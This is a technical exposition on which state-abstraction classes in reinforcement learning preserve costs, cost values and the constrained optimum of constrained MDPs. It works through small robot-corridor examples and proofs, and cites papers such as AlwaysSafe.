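# Which State Abstractions Preserve Costs and Safety Constraints as Well as Reward

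## What does it mean for a state abstraction to keep a constraint?

A state abstraction is a rule for treating different situations in a decision problem as the same. A delivery robot can usually ignore the colour of the walls it drives past, which leaves its planner fewer cases to work through. State abstractions are studied in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards, and most of the theory is about which details a planner can drop without losing reward. Many practical problems also have a second quantity to keep low, such as collisions, heat in a motor or money spent. A detail that doesn't affect the reward can still affect this second quantity, and a planner that has dropped the detail can no longer act on it.

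### Decision problems with a cost and a budget

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a transition function P, a discount factor γ and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t.

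A policy π gives, for every state s, the probability π(a|s) of choosing each action a. Its reward value V_R at a state is the discounted total it can expect from there:

V_R(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [ R(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · V_R(s′) ]

The bracketed term is the Q-value of action a, the value of taking a once and then following the policy. If that policy is optimal, the term is the optimal Q-value. A finite MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state.

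A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, has the same parts plus a cost function C(s,a) and a budget b. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 2021), a book that dates from 1999, covers the general theory, including solution by linear programming. Replacing R with C in the formula above gives the cost value V_C. The task is to maximise V_R among policies for which V_C is at most b, with both values averaged over the starting states. The constrained optimum is the highest V_R among these policies.

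Papers add up costs differently. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) sums them over a fixed number of steps without discounting, while *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* sums them until the process enters a set of terminal states. The definitions below work with any of these conventions.

The budget limits a policy's average cost over many runs. Simão and colleagues count a policy as unsafe when its expected cost exceeds the budget, so a safe policy can still incur a cost on a particular run. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes the constraint as reducing the set of all possible policies to those within the budget. An abstraction also reduces the set of policies.

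In a constrained problem, unlike an unconstrained one, the best policy may have to randomise, which matters when merging states. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite a theorem of Altman's for problems where every run ends within a bounded time: if any policy meets the budget, then some policy that always uses the same probabilities in the same state is optimal. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy of this kind that uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomisation. With one budget, that policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* contains the matching result for long-run averages, that some optimal policy randomises in no more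 states than there are constraints.

People often state safety requirements as yes-or-no conditions, without a cost function. A safety predicate is a property such as "a collision occurs". For states, it is a label that marks each one as safe or unsafe, while properties of whole paths need separate tools. A label converts easily into a cost. Mani and colleagues use a cost function that is 1 on the states to avoid and 0 elsewhere, and in their driving task each collision incurs a cost, with a threshold of 1. Chow and colleagues motivate the CMDP with two versions of safety, one that concerns whether the agent reaches certain states and one that limits its visits to undesirable ones. The two can differ. If every visit has a cost of 1 and there is no discount, V_C is the expected number of visits, which equals the probability of ever visiting only when a run can contain at most one visit.

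### A corridor with a person in it

A small example shows what can go wrong. A robot faces one of two corridors with equal probability: K, which is clear, or W, which has a person in it. In both, the action "fast" earns a reward of 1 and "slow" earns 0.8, and then the episode ends, so discounting has no effect. Only "fast" in W has a cost, which is 1, and the budget is 0.1. Because this cost can occur at most once per episode, the cost value is also the probability that the robot drives fast past a person.

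Let x be the probability of "fast" in K and y the probability of "fast" in W. Then

return = 0.8 + 0.1x + 0.1y
cost = 0.5y

Without the budget, the best policy is to drive fast everywhere, which gives a return of 1 and a cost of 0.5, five times the budget. The budget doesn't limit x, so x should still be 1, but y can be at most 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The constrained optimum is to drive fast always in K and one time in five in W, for a return of 0.92 at a cost of exactly 0.1. This policy randomizes only in W, as the bound for a single constraint would suggest. The best deterministic policy within the budget always drives slowly in W and gets a return of 0.9.

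Simão and colleagues analyze a problem with the same structure. Their agent lands with probability p in a state where the rewarding action costs 1, and the best policy takes that action with probability c/p, where c is the budget. The corridor has p = 0.5 and c = 0.1. The optimal policy is also random in a larger cliff-walking problem in their supplement, where it takes each of two paths half of the time so that the expected cost equals the budget of 2.

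A rule that lets a robot rush past a person in one encounter out of five is arguably a poor model of safety. If the event must never happen, the budget should be 0, and the optimum in the corridor is then 0.9 with no randomisation. The example uses a positive budget because that is the general case. The loss from merging is larger at a budget of 0.

### Blocks and the abstract model

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state of the original problem (a ground state) to an abstract state. The ground states that share an abstract state form a block. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) equivalently defines an abstraction as a partition, a collection of disjoint sets that together cover the state space. Any policy on the blocks induces a policy on the ground states. The robot looks up the block that contains its current state and follows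 the policy for that block, so it behaves identically in all states of a block.

Abel's example is a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. The robot's sideways position does not affect the way out, so a map that records only progress along the hall reduces a grid of N × M cells to M abstract states. Now suppose a wet patch along the left wall sometimes makes the robot fall but does not slow it down. The rewards are unchanged, so the map still looks harmless if we check only rewards, but it has discarded the coordinate the robot needs to avoid falling.

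To plan with an abstraction one usually wants a smaller model to plan in. Simão and colleagues build the abstract CMDP by averaging. Each ground state s in a block gets a weight w(s), the weights in a block add up to 1, and the reward and cost of an action in the abstract state B are

R(B,a) = Σ_{s in B} w(s) · R(s,a)
C(B,a) = Σ_{s in B} w(s) · C(s,a)

The probability of moving from one block to another is the weighted average of the probabilities that each state in the first block leads to any state in the second. A block's starting probability is the sum of its states' starting probabilities, and the budget is unchanged.

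Merging K and W gives a model with one state in which the robot chooses an action. "Fast" earns 1 there and "slow" earns 0.8, whatever the weights, because both corridors have the same rewards. The abstract cost of "fast" equals the weight on W. If the weights are one half each, matching how often the robot encounters each corridor, that cost is 0.5, and a planner will choose "fast" with probability 0.2. The return is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

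| Policy | Fast in K | Fast in W | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Constrained optimum, K and W kept apart | 1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.1 |
| Best policy within budget, K and W merged | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.1 |

Each policy is a point (x, y) in the unit square. The budget allows only points with y at most 0.2, and the merge allows only points with x = y. The best policy within the budget has x = 1, but the merged robot can stay within the budget only if x is at most 0.2, which means driving slowly down empty corridors at least four times out of five.

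Wrong weights cause a different problem, because they make the abstract cost of "fast" too low or too high. With a weight of 0.25 on W, that cost falls to 0.25. The planner then picks "fast" with probability 0.4, and the robot's true cost is 0.2, twice the budget. With a weight of 0.1 or less, the planner picks "fast" every time and the true cost is 0.5. With all the weight on W, the planner picks "fast" with probability 0.1, so the true cost is only 0.05 and the return drops to 0.82.

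So the choice of weights can turn a loss of reward into a breach of the constraint. The right weights are obvious in the corridor but not in longer problems, because how often an agent visits each state of a block depends on its policy, which the planner is still looking for. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, found the same sensitivity for ordinary single-objective problems. His loss bounds show benefits to weighting states by the invariant distribution of a suitable policy, which is the long-run share of time the policy spends in each state.

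### Three things an abstraction may keep

"Keeping the constraint" could mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from a proof of one that a reader takes for another.

The most local property an abstraction can keep is the immediate cost. An abstraction keeps it if merged states have equal C(s,a) for every action. The corridor merge does not keep it, because "fast" has cost 0 in K and 1 in W.

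An abstraction keeps the cost value if, for every policy that acts on abstract states, the expected total cost computed in the abstract model equals the true expected total cost from every ground state in the starting block. The corridor merge also fails this test. A policy that chooses "fast" with probability 0.2 has a cost value of 0 from K and 0.2 from W, but the model gives 0.1 for both. A weaker version requires only that the model's cost value match the true average over starting states. The corridor merge meets this requirement only when K and W are weighted equally.

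The last thing an abstraction can keep is the constrained optimum, the highest return possible within the budget. An abstraction keeps it if some policy on the blocks meets the budget in the original problem and reaches the same return. In a plain MDP, Abel defines the value loss as the difference between the true optimum and the best policy that the abstraction can represent. The corridor's ordinary value loss is zero, since the robot can still drive fast everywhere after merging and collect 1. Its constrained value loss is 0.92 − 0.84 = 0.08. Abel also cautions, and this holds with constraints too, that a learning algorithm may fail to find a good abstract policy even when one exists, and cannot find one when none does.

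None of the three follows from another in general. Equal immediate costs do not imply equal cost values. If each corridor has a door in front of it, and going through either door costs nothing, then merging the two doors while keeping K and W separate preserves every immediate cost. Yet under a policy that always drives fast, the cost value is 0 at one door and 1 at the other. Equal cost values do not imply equal immediate costs either. If two routes have the same toll, paid at the entrance on one and at the exit on the other, their undiscounted totals are equal under any policy, but the first step costs 1 on one route and 0 on the other.

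The supplement to *AlwaysSafe* gives a three-state problem in which an abstraction preserves the cost values but not the constrained optimum. The agent can stay, at no cost and no reward, or move to another state at a cost of 1, and the reward for moving depends on the state it leaves. Each action costs the same in every state, so all three states can be merged into one block with no error in any cost calculation. But the optimal policy for the full problem is not the same in all three states, and a policy defined on a single block has to treat them alike. The poster by Simão and colleagues states that the abstract policy is safe but might be suboptimal.

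The constrained optimum can also stay the same when the abstraction does not preserve costs, depending on the budget. For any budget b up to 0.5, the corridor example's constrained optimum is 0.9 + 0.2b with the corridors kept separate and 0.8 + 0.4b with them merged. The gap, 0.1 − 0.2b, is widest at b = 0, where the robot can never drive fast if the corridors are merged. It closes at b = 0.5, where the constraint no longer binds, so testing this abstraction only under a generous budget would not reveal the problem.

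Which of the three matters depends on how the abstraction is used. A designer who wants a guarantee that a policy stays within budget needs correct cost values and may accept a lower return. Simão and colleagues use the abstract model to check the safety of a policy defined on the ground states, so the policy can act differently in states that the abstraction merges. In one version of their algorithm, the agent follows this ground policy only if its expected cost stays within budget under every model still consistent with the data. Otherwise, it follows the abstract policy. A designer who plans to run the abstract policy, and wants it to be as good as any policy that stays within budget, also needs the abstraction to preserve the constrained optimum.

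### What it takes for a class to guarantee something

The literature sorts abstractions into classes such as model-irrelevance, Q*-irrelevance and policy-irrelevance. Abel defines a class by a condition on pairs of states. An abstraction belongs to the class if every pair it merges satisfies the condition, but it need not merge every pair that does.

The identity map merges no states, so it can't violate the condition that defines a class and therefore belongs to every class. It also preserves all costs, all cost values, and the constrained optimum under any budget. Every class thus has at least one member that respects every constraint. Finding such a member doesn't show that the class guarantees this, because a class guarantees a property only if all of its members have it, including the coarsest.

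The theory already treats reward this way. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, report that for four of the five classes they consider, a policy that is optimal in the abstract model is also optimal in the ground problem. They give no such guarantee for the fifth class, which preserves only the optimal action, because in some examples the abstract policy is suboptimal, even though many other abstractions in the class do no harm. In their grid-world illustration, this class gives the greatest compaction, keeping a single coordinate out of four state variables, but planning on that coordinate alone yields a suboptimal policy.

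Abel reproduces a theorem that orders the classes from the strictest condition to the loosest, with each class contained in all the looser ones. A guarantee for one class therefore holds for every stricter class, and a counterexample in one class also rules out the guarantee for every looser class. For costs, we should look for a counterexample in the strictest class whose condition the merge of K and W satisfies.

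## Which of the standard reward-based abstractions keep a cost the reward does not mention?

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) gives the usual classification of state abstractions. It defines five classes by conditions on rewards, values computed from rewards, or transitions between blocks. None of these conditions includes a cost, so an abstraction in these classes keeps a cost only when the cost happens to follow the reward or the transitions.

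### The five conditions

Let P(B|s,a) be the probability that action a takes the agent from state s into block B. Q^π(s,a) is the reward Q-value under policy π, and Q* and V* are the optimal reward values. In Abel's formulation, an abstraction may merge two states s₁ and s₂ under these conditions:

- Model-irrelevance (φ_model): R(s₁,a) = R(s₂,a) and P(B|s₁,a) = P(B|s₂,a), for every action a and every block B.
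- Qπ-irrelevance (φ_Qπ): Q^π(s₁,a) = Q^π(s₂,a), for every action a and every policy π.
- Q*-irrelevance (φ_Q*): Q*(s₁,a) = Q*(s₂,a), for every action a.
- a*-irrelevance (φ_a*): the same action is optimal in both states, and V*(s₁) = V*(s₂).
- Policy-irrelevance (φ_π*): the same action is optimal in both states.

The list is ordered from the strictest class to the loosest. Model-irrelevance is another name for stochastic bisimulation, as the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) notes.

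Under model-irrelevance, the sequence of blocks, actions and rewards is itself an MDP. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (Hao, Su and colleagues, 2024) points out that a learner can therefore run any ordinary algorithm on the blocks, and that the looser conditions don't guarantee this. But learning can succeed without that guarantee, and Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning, which updates an estimate of Q* after every step, finds an optimal policy under the first three conditions. Under a*-irrelevance, the estimates may never converge unless the agent gathers experience with a fixed policy, though the actions they rank highest are still optimal. Under policy-irrelevance, the estimates can converge but yield a suboptimal policy.

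The looser conditions allow much smaller models. In Walsh and colleagues' grid world, a state consists of two coordinates, a Color, and a Counter. Color and Counter each take d values, and the agent has an action for raising each. The reward for raising Color falls as Color rises, while the reward for raising Counter is always −1. Q*-irrelevance drops Counter but keeps Color, because Color affects the value of an action, even though that action is never the best one. a*-irrelevance drops both. The full problem has on the order of d² states, Q*-irrelevance reduces this to the order of d, and a*-irrelevance reduces it to a number that does not depend on d.

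If the problem had a cost that depended on Counter, Q*-irrelevance and a*-irrelevance would both hide that cost. Model-irrelevance would also allow dropping Counter, because Counter affects no reward and no other variable. A cost that depended on Color would still be visible after Q*-irrelevance but not after a*-irrelevance.

Abel states the condition for Qπ-irrelevance for all policies, which needs correcting because model-irrelevance doesn't imply it in that form. If each of the two corridors from before, K (clear) and W (with a person in it), has a door in front of it, model-irrelevance merges the doors as well as the corridors. But a policy that drives fast in K and slowly in W is worth γ at one door and 0.8γ at the other, so the doors differ in Q^π. The implication holds if π ranges only over block policies, which behave identically in all states of a block. This restriction doesn't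 lower the best achievable reward, since some block policy is optimal, but it does matter for the constraint, because the best deterministic policy within the corridor's budget drives fast in K and slowly in W, which no block policy can do.

### Why model-irrelevance merges the two corridors

K and W have the same rewards, and every action in either state ends the episode. The coarsest model-irrelevance abstraction therefore merges them. That abstraction also belongs to the four looser classes. Merging K and W loses the immediate cost, the cost value and the constrained optimum, so none of the five classes guarantees to preserve any of the three.

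*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) keeps the same definition. It measures the distance between two state-action pairs by adding the difference in their rewards to a discounted distance between their next-state distributions. In the standard version of this measure, two states are at distance zero exactly when the coarsest bisimulation merges them. Driving fast in K and driving fast in W have the same reward and the same next state, so their distance is zero.

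Hao and colleagues explain model-irrelevance by splitting a state into relevant and irrelevant features. The relevant features must evolve independently of the irrelevant ones, but the irrelevant features may depend on the relevant ones. A side effect of the agent's behaviour can therefore count as irrelevant. If a robot knocks over a vase, and the broken vase doesn't block the robot or change its reward, an abstraction may drop the vase from the state, even though the robot's path determines whether it breaks.

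Model-irrelevance also merges a crash that stops the robot for good with an arrival at the goal, because no reward follows either state. Any difference in reward on the way there belongs to the earlier state and action. If two earlier states earn the same reward for their last step, model-irrelevance can merge them too, even if one leads to the crash and the other to the goal.

An error in the cost is also hard to notice. When merged states have equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving to each block, averaging these rewards and probabilities gives the same result under any weights, so the predicted return of every block policy is exact. Only the predicted cost depends on the weights. If engineers estimate the model from logs in which 10% of the visits are to W, perhaps because they tested the robot at night, the predicted cost of "always fast" is 0.1, but the actual cost is 0.5. The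 robot earns the predicted return of 1, so comparing predicted with actual returns doesn't reveal the error.

Better data would fix that case, but sometimes no fixed weights are right. If the robot first chooses a corridor from a lobby, with no reward or cost for the choice, the correct weight on W is the probability that the robot enters W, which depends on the plan. With equal weights, "fast" costs 0.5 in the model whichever corridor the robot has chosen, so the planner picks "fast" one time in five and has no basis for choosing between K and W. If the robot enters W, its true cost is 0.2, twice the budget. The best plan is to enter K and drive fast, which earns 1 at no cost. A block policy can carry out this plan, so the abstraction keeps the constrained optimum here, but the planner cannot identify it from the abstract model.

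Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the underlying difficulty with a four-state problem in which two states share a block. If the two states are weighted equally, one action leads from this block to block A with probability 0.5, but if the agent has just arrived from A, the true probability is 1. If the agent repeats an action inside the block many times, it must remember which block it came from, however long ago that was, to predict where it will go next. Allen and colleagues conclude that the fixed weights must be replaced by a belief, a probability distribution over the states in the block that depends on the agent's whole history. Model-irrelevance removes this difficulty for rewards and for moves between blocks, because both are the same for every state in a block, but not for a cost that varies within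 a block.

### Costs readable from the reward

Model-irrelevance preserves any cost that is constant on blocks, meaning that C(s,a) = c(A,a) for every state s in block A. For every block policy and any choice of weights, such a cost's value in the abstract model equals its true value from every ground state.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Let V_n(s) be the expected discounted cost of the first n steps from s, so that V_0 is zero everywhere. Assume that V_n has a single value v_n(B) on each block B. For any state s in block A,

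V_{n+1}(s) = Σ_a π(a|A) · [ c(A,a) + γ · Σ_B P(B|s,a) · v_n(B) ]

Model-irrelevance makes P(B|s,a) the same for all s in A, and nothing else on the right-hand side depends on s, so V_{n+1} is constant on A. The same formula gives the (n+1)-step cost in the abstract model, so the two costs agree at every n. This proves the result for costs summed over a fixed number of steps, and letting n grow proves it for the discounted total.

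We use equal rewards to identify which costs are constant on blocks, but this proof does not need them. Merged states agree in R(s,a) for every action, so they also agree in any cost that is a function of R(s,a). We can call such a cost readable from the reward, and every abstraction in the class keeps its value. The constrained optimum is also preserved, because averaging any ground policy's action probabilities over each block, weighted by how often the policy visits each state, gives a block policy with the same return and cost.

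A cost may also depend on the block the agent moves to. If entering block B from block A costs c(A,a,B), the expected immediate cost is the sum of P(B|s,a) · c(A,a,B) over all blocks B, which is again the same for every state s in A. The abstraction therefore preserves a cost for entering a danger zone if the zone is a block or a union of blocks, but model-irrelevance doesn't guarantee that it is.

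A cost is "readable" from the reward only if it is a function of R(s,a), which is an expected reward. Suppose one investment always returns 0, and another gains or loses 1 on the toss of a coin. Both have an expected reward of 0, and if they lead to the same next state, model-irrelevance merges them. A cost of 1 for every loss has an expected value of 0 for the first investment and 0.5 for the second. This cost can be calculated from the individual payments but not from R(s,a), so the abstraction loses it.

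In the corridor, the cost can't be inferred from the reward at all, because "fast" earns exactly 1 in both K and W, whether or not a person is there.

### What the looser classes lose

Qπ-irrelevance and Q*-irrelevance don't preserve even costs that can be computed from the reward. They group states by total discounted reward, and a smaller reward now can give the same total as a larger one later.

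A press starts in one of two modes with equal probability. In mode 1, the action "stamp" makes the press strike immediately with a force of 0.9. In mode 2, "stamp" winds the press up for one step, and on the next step the press strikes with a force of 1, whatever the agent does. "Rest" earns nothing in either mode and ends the episode. The reward equals the force, and the discount factor is 0.9. Stamping is therefore worth 0.9 in both modes under every policy, since the delayed reward in mode 2 is discounted to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so both conditions allow the two modes to be merged.

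Let the cost be the heat from the strike, equal to the square of the force. The reward fully determines this cost. In mode 1, stamping has an immediate cost of 0.81. In mode 2, the cost is 0 at first and 1 on the next step, for a discounted total of 0.9. The merge therefore keeps neither the immediate cost nor the cost value.

It doesn't keep the constrained optimum either. With a heat budget of 0.405, the best policy always stamps in mode 1 and never in mode 2, which uses the whole budget and gives a return of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. After the merge, the agent must stamp with the same probability x in both modes, at an expected cost of 0.855x. The budget limits x to about 0.474, so the return drops to about 0.426. Model-irrelevance would have kept the modes separate, because the first reward is 0.9 in one and 0 in the other.

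Qπ-irrelevance protects the value of a cost that is a fixed multiple of the reward, such as a 10% tax on the agent's earnings. Each block policy's cost value is then the same multiple of its reward value, which Qπ-irrelevance preserves. The constrained optimum is also preserved, because a budget on this cost only caps the return, and block policies can reach any return between the worst possible and the best. Immediate costs are still not preserved, because a tax on the press is due at different times in the two modes.

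Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, prove a result that tells us exactly what has gone missing. Suppose an abstraction keeps Q*, and the current block and action also determine the probabilities of the next block. Then one can recover the expected reward by subtraction:

R(A,a) = Q*(A,a) − γ · Σ_B P(B|A,a) · max_a′ Q*(B,a′)

The abstraction then satisfies model-irrelevance and again preserves readable costs. The two modes of the press fail the added requirement because one ends the episode and the other leads to a second step.

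Q*-irrelevance has another weakness under a budget. Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a and then following the best policy for reward, but that policy may exceed the budget. Suppose a robot can drive fast or slow in each of two rooms. Driving fast earns 1 at a cost of 1 in both rooms. Driving slow costs nothing, and it earns 0.8 in the first room but only 0.1 in the second. At the door to each room, the robot can enter, or it can leave and earn 0.5. Without discounting, entering has an optimal value of 1 and leaving a value of 0.5 at both doors, so Q*-irrelevance merges the doors, although it keeps the rooms separate.

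If the budget is 0, the robot can only drive slowly, so it should enter the first room, for a return of 0.8, and turn away from the second, for a return of 0.5. If it starts at each door half the time, its average return is 0.65. Once the doors share a block, the best it can do is turn away from both, for a return of 0.5. Here too the reward determines the cost, because the cost is 1 exactly when the reward is 1.

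Both rooms have the same optimal action, "fast", with the same value of 1, so a*-irrelevance merges them. Suppose the robot starts in each room with equal probability and has a budget of 0.5. If it can tell the rooms apart, it should drive slowly in the first and fast in the second, for an average return of (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9. After the merge, it has to drive fast with the same probability z in both rooms, where z is at most 0.5. Its average return is then z + 0.45 · (1 − z), which is 0.725 at z = 0.5.

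The abstraction preserves every cost in this example, since each action costs the same in both rooms. The loss comes entirely from discarded reward information: a*-irrelevance drops the value of the second-best action, which an unconstrained agent never needs. An agent on a budget has to take the second-best action some of the time, and it should do so where it gives up the least reward.

Policy-irrelevance abstraction, which merges states that share an optimal action, loses the cost information and can also mislead a planner about reward. Suppose a robot can enter one of two rooms. Driving fast earns 1 in the first room and 0.2 in the second, driving slowly earns nothing in either, and entering the second room earns a bonus of 0.1. Driving fast is optimal in both rooms, so the abstraction merges them. The abstract model then gives both rooms the same future value, and the planner chooses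 the second room for its bonus. Its true return is 0.3, but it could have earned 1 in the first room.

Abel's survey table lists the value loss of policy-irrelevance as zero, while the theorem he quotes states that the class doesn't always preserve the optimal policy. Both can be true. Some optimal policy takes the same action in every state of a block, so the abstraction can represent it, but planning in the abstract model may not find it. The lobby example had the same structure, with cost in place of reward.

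### Classes defined without reward

Allen and colleagues define a Markov state abstraction without using reward, which might avoid these problems. The agent's belief about which ground state it is in, given the current block, must not change when it also takes earlier blocks and actions into account. They prove that two conditions are together sufficient for this. First, the blocks before and after a step must give the same probabilities for the action taken as the ground states do. Second, the probability of the next state given the current one, divided by its overall probability, must be the same for ground states and blocks.

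This definition rules out the merge in the lobby example, which model-irrelevance allowed. If the robot remembers that it chose W, it knows which corridor it is in, so history matters and the abstraction isn't Markov. In the original example, though, chance decides which corridor the robot meets, and its history of blocks and actions doesn't help to predict which. Its belief stays at one half for each corridor, so K and W can share a block, and the constrained optimum is lost again. Unlike model-irrelevance, the Markov condition ensures that the expected cost of 0.5 for driving fast in the merged corridor stays right, on average, whatever the robot did before.

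Allen and colleagues' training method encodes a form of kinematic inseparability, a slightly stronger condition. This condition lets two states share a block only if the agent reaches them from the same states and actions with the same probabilities, and each action leads from them to the same next states with the same probabilities. K and W also meet it.

Their experiments suggest which costs would be preserved in practice. They trained an encoder, a learned function from observations to a compact representation, on noisy images of a 6 × 6 grid without any rewards. It recovered the layout of the grid, and a standard deep reinforcement learner that used the representation did as well as one that received the true coordinates. A cost for entering particular cells could be computed from such a representation, since cells differ in where they lead. A cost that depends on the person in W might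 not be, because the person's presence doesn't affect where the robot can go.

Ni and colleagues study encoders that predict the future. The simplest requirement is that the current representation and action determine the distribution of the next representation. This is not enough on its own, because an encoder that maps every input to the same constant satisfies it. Requiring the representation to predict the expected reward as well gives model-irrelevance, which Ni and colleagues call self-predictive abstraction.

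A stricter class predicts the next observation instead of the next representation. Ni and colleagues' definition of an observation-predictive abstraction also includes reward prediction. In an ordinary MDP, where the agent observes the full state, merged states must have the same probability of moving to each individual ground state. K and W can still be merged because they have the same rewards and both lead to the end of the episode. The observation requirement constrains only what the agent observes next, not what it observes now.

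Predicting the next observation does limit the damage. If s₁ and s₂ lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, then under any policy all later costs agree, and

Q_C(s₁,a) − Q_C(s₂,a) = C(s₁,a) − C(s₂,a)

where Q_C is the Q-value computed with costs. Merged states can differ in the cost of the current step and nowhere else, although the errors may add up if the agent passes through many such blocks. If the cost depends only on the action and the next state, there is no difference at all. The cost is then constant on blocks, and the earlier proof covers it.

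So whether the abstraction keeps a harm can depend on when the harm becomes visible. If the robot knocks the person over and the next camera image shows them on the floor, K and W have different next states and the abstraction must separate them. If the person jumps aside and is out of view a moment later, the next images may be the same, in which case the abstraction can merge K and W.

Requiring an abstraction to reconstruct the current observation closes this gap. Ni and colleagues show that in an MDP this requirement implies all of their other conditions. It also keeps every cost, because if the exact state can be recovered, no states have been merged. Allen and colleagues object to reconstruction for this reason, arguing that an abstraction should discard as much as it can and that a model that reproduces the full state in effect discards nothing.

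#### Evaluating one policy

Some reward-free conditions handle the corridor merge correctly for a narrower task, off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected by one policy, b, to estimate how well a target policy π would do. Hao and colleagues call an abstraction ρ^π-irrelevant if merged states have the same ratio ρ = π(a|s)/b(a|s) for every action. They prove that sequential importance sampling then gives the same expected result on blocks as on ground states. This method multiplies each recorded reward by the ratios of the actions up to that point, and recorded costs can replace the rewards in the formula.

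Suppose the logged policy drove fast half of the time in both corridors, and the engineers want to estimate the cost of a policy that drives fast one time in five. The ratio for "fast" is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in both corridors, so K and W may share a block. Half of the logged visits are to W, and half of those were fast. Each fast visit to W has a cost of 1 and a weight of 0.4, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, which is correct. The merge does no harm because the method uses each logged cost directly instead of assigning a single cost to the block.

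This calculation needs logs that start from the right mix of corridors. With only 10% of the visits in W, it would give 0.02. Hao and colleagues also define w^π-irrelevance, a condition on the ratio of how often the target policy visits a state and takes an action there to how often this happens in the data. If the robot meets one corridor after another, half of them with a person, but the data contain only 10% W, the ratio in W is nine times the ratio in K, so W and K cannot be merged under this condition. To find abstractions that satisfy it, Hao and colleagues construct a time-reversed version of the decision process.

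Both conditions give an average over starting states for one policy chosen in advance. They don't give the policy's cost from K or from W separately, and they don't help find the best policy within a budget. Hao and colleagues also use the name Q^π-irrelevance for a condition on a single target policy, which is much weaker than the similarly named class in the list above.

#### Starting from chosen features

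*Building Incomplete but Accurate Models*, by Talvitie, Wolfe and Singh, groups observations by the features someone wants to predict, then looks for the smallest refinement of these groups that allows those features to be predicted accurately. If "a person is present" is one of the features, the initial grouping already separates K from W, and refining it only adds distinctions. The method doesn't use reward, but someone has to know in advance that the person matters. Cost-model irrelevance, which is model-irrelevance with the cost function in place of the reward function, also requires this knowledge.

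### The classes compared

The entries below describe what every abstraction in a class preserves. "Cost value" means the value of each block policy from every ground state, and a cost is "readable" if it is a function of the expected immediate reward R(s,a).

| Class | Immediate cost | Cost value | Constrained optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | Readable costs only | Readable costs only | Readable costs only |
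| Qπ-irrelevance | No | Fixed multiples of the reward only | Fixed multiples of the reward only |
| Q*-irrelevance | No | No | No |
| a*-irrelevance | No | No | No |
| Policy-irrelevance | No | No | No |
| Markov state abstraction | No | No | No |
| ρ^π- or w^π-irrelevance | No | Only an average, for one policy, from recorded costs | No |
| Observation-predictive | Readable costs, and costs set by the action and next state | Same as for immediate cost | Same as for immediate cost |
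| Reconstruction of the current state | Yes | Yes | Yes |

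## What is guaranteed when the cost is written into the definition?

The reward-based classes can all merge the clear corridor K with the occupied corridor W, because their conditions don't include a cost. If the cost replaces the reward in the condition, the abstraction gives the exact cost of its policies but can lose reward. If merged states must agree in both reward and cost, the abstraction also preserves the constrained optimum, but usually has more blocks.

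### Replacing the reward with the cost

In *AlwaysSafe*, Simão and colleagues call an abstraction cost-model-irrelevant if any two states s₁ and s₂ that it merges satisfy

C(s₁,a) = C(s₂,a) and P(B|s₁,a) = P(B|s₂,a)

for every action a and every block B. This is model-irrelevance with C in place of R. It keeps K and W apart, and so it also separates the doors that lead to them. But it can merge two clear corridors when only one of them contains a parcel worth collecting.

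An abstraction in this class gives the right cost value for every policy defined on its blocks, from every starting state and whatever weights the model uses. Simão and colleagues only sketch the proof, by analogy with the known result for reward. The earlier induction for readable costs fills in the details, since it needed only that states in the same block have the same cost and the same probability of moving to each block. In *AlwaysSafe* a problem lasts a fixed number of steps and a policy π(a|B,t) may depend on the step t, so the induction runs backwards from the last step, after which no cost remains.

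### Keeping the variables that influence the cost

Checking the condition for every pair of states is impractical in a large problem, but many problems have a structure that makes it unnecessary. In a factored CMDP, a state is a list of variables, such as a robot's position, its motor temperature and the location of its target. Each variable's next value depends on only a few variables, called its parents. The cost also depends on only a few variables.

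Simão and colleagues start with the variables that the cost depends on directly. They add the parents of these variables under any action, then the parents' parents, until there is nothing left to add. The abstraction keeps this set and drops the rest. If a robot arm must not overheat, for example, the set might contain the motor's temperature and its recent use, but not the location of the object the arm is reaching for.

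In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Simão (2023) proves that the resulting abstraction is always cost-model-irrelevant. Merged states have equal costs because the cost depends only on kept variables. The probability of entering a block is the probability that the kept variables take certain values. All the parents of these variables are also kept, so the dropped variables do not affect this probability.

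This construction puts all states into one block if the cost depends only on the action, and merges none if every variable influences the cost. The construction doesn't always find the smallest abstraction. Suppose a machine can have one or both of two permanent faults, and running it costs 1 if at least one is present. Two blocks, "faulty" and "sound", would be enough, but the construction keeps both fault variables and produces four.

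### A safe policy and a better one

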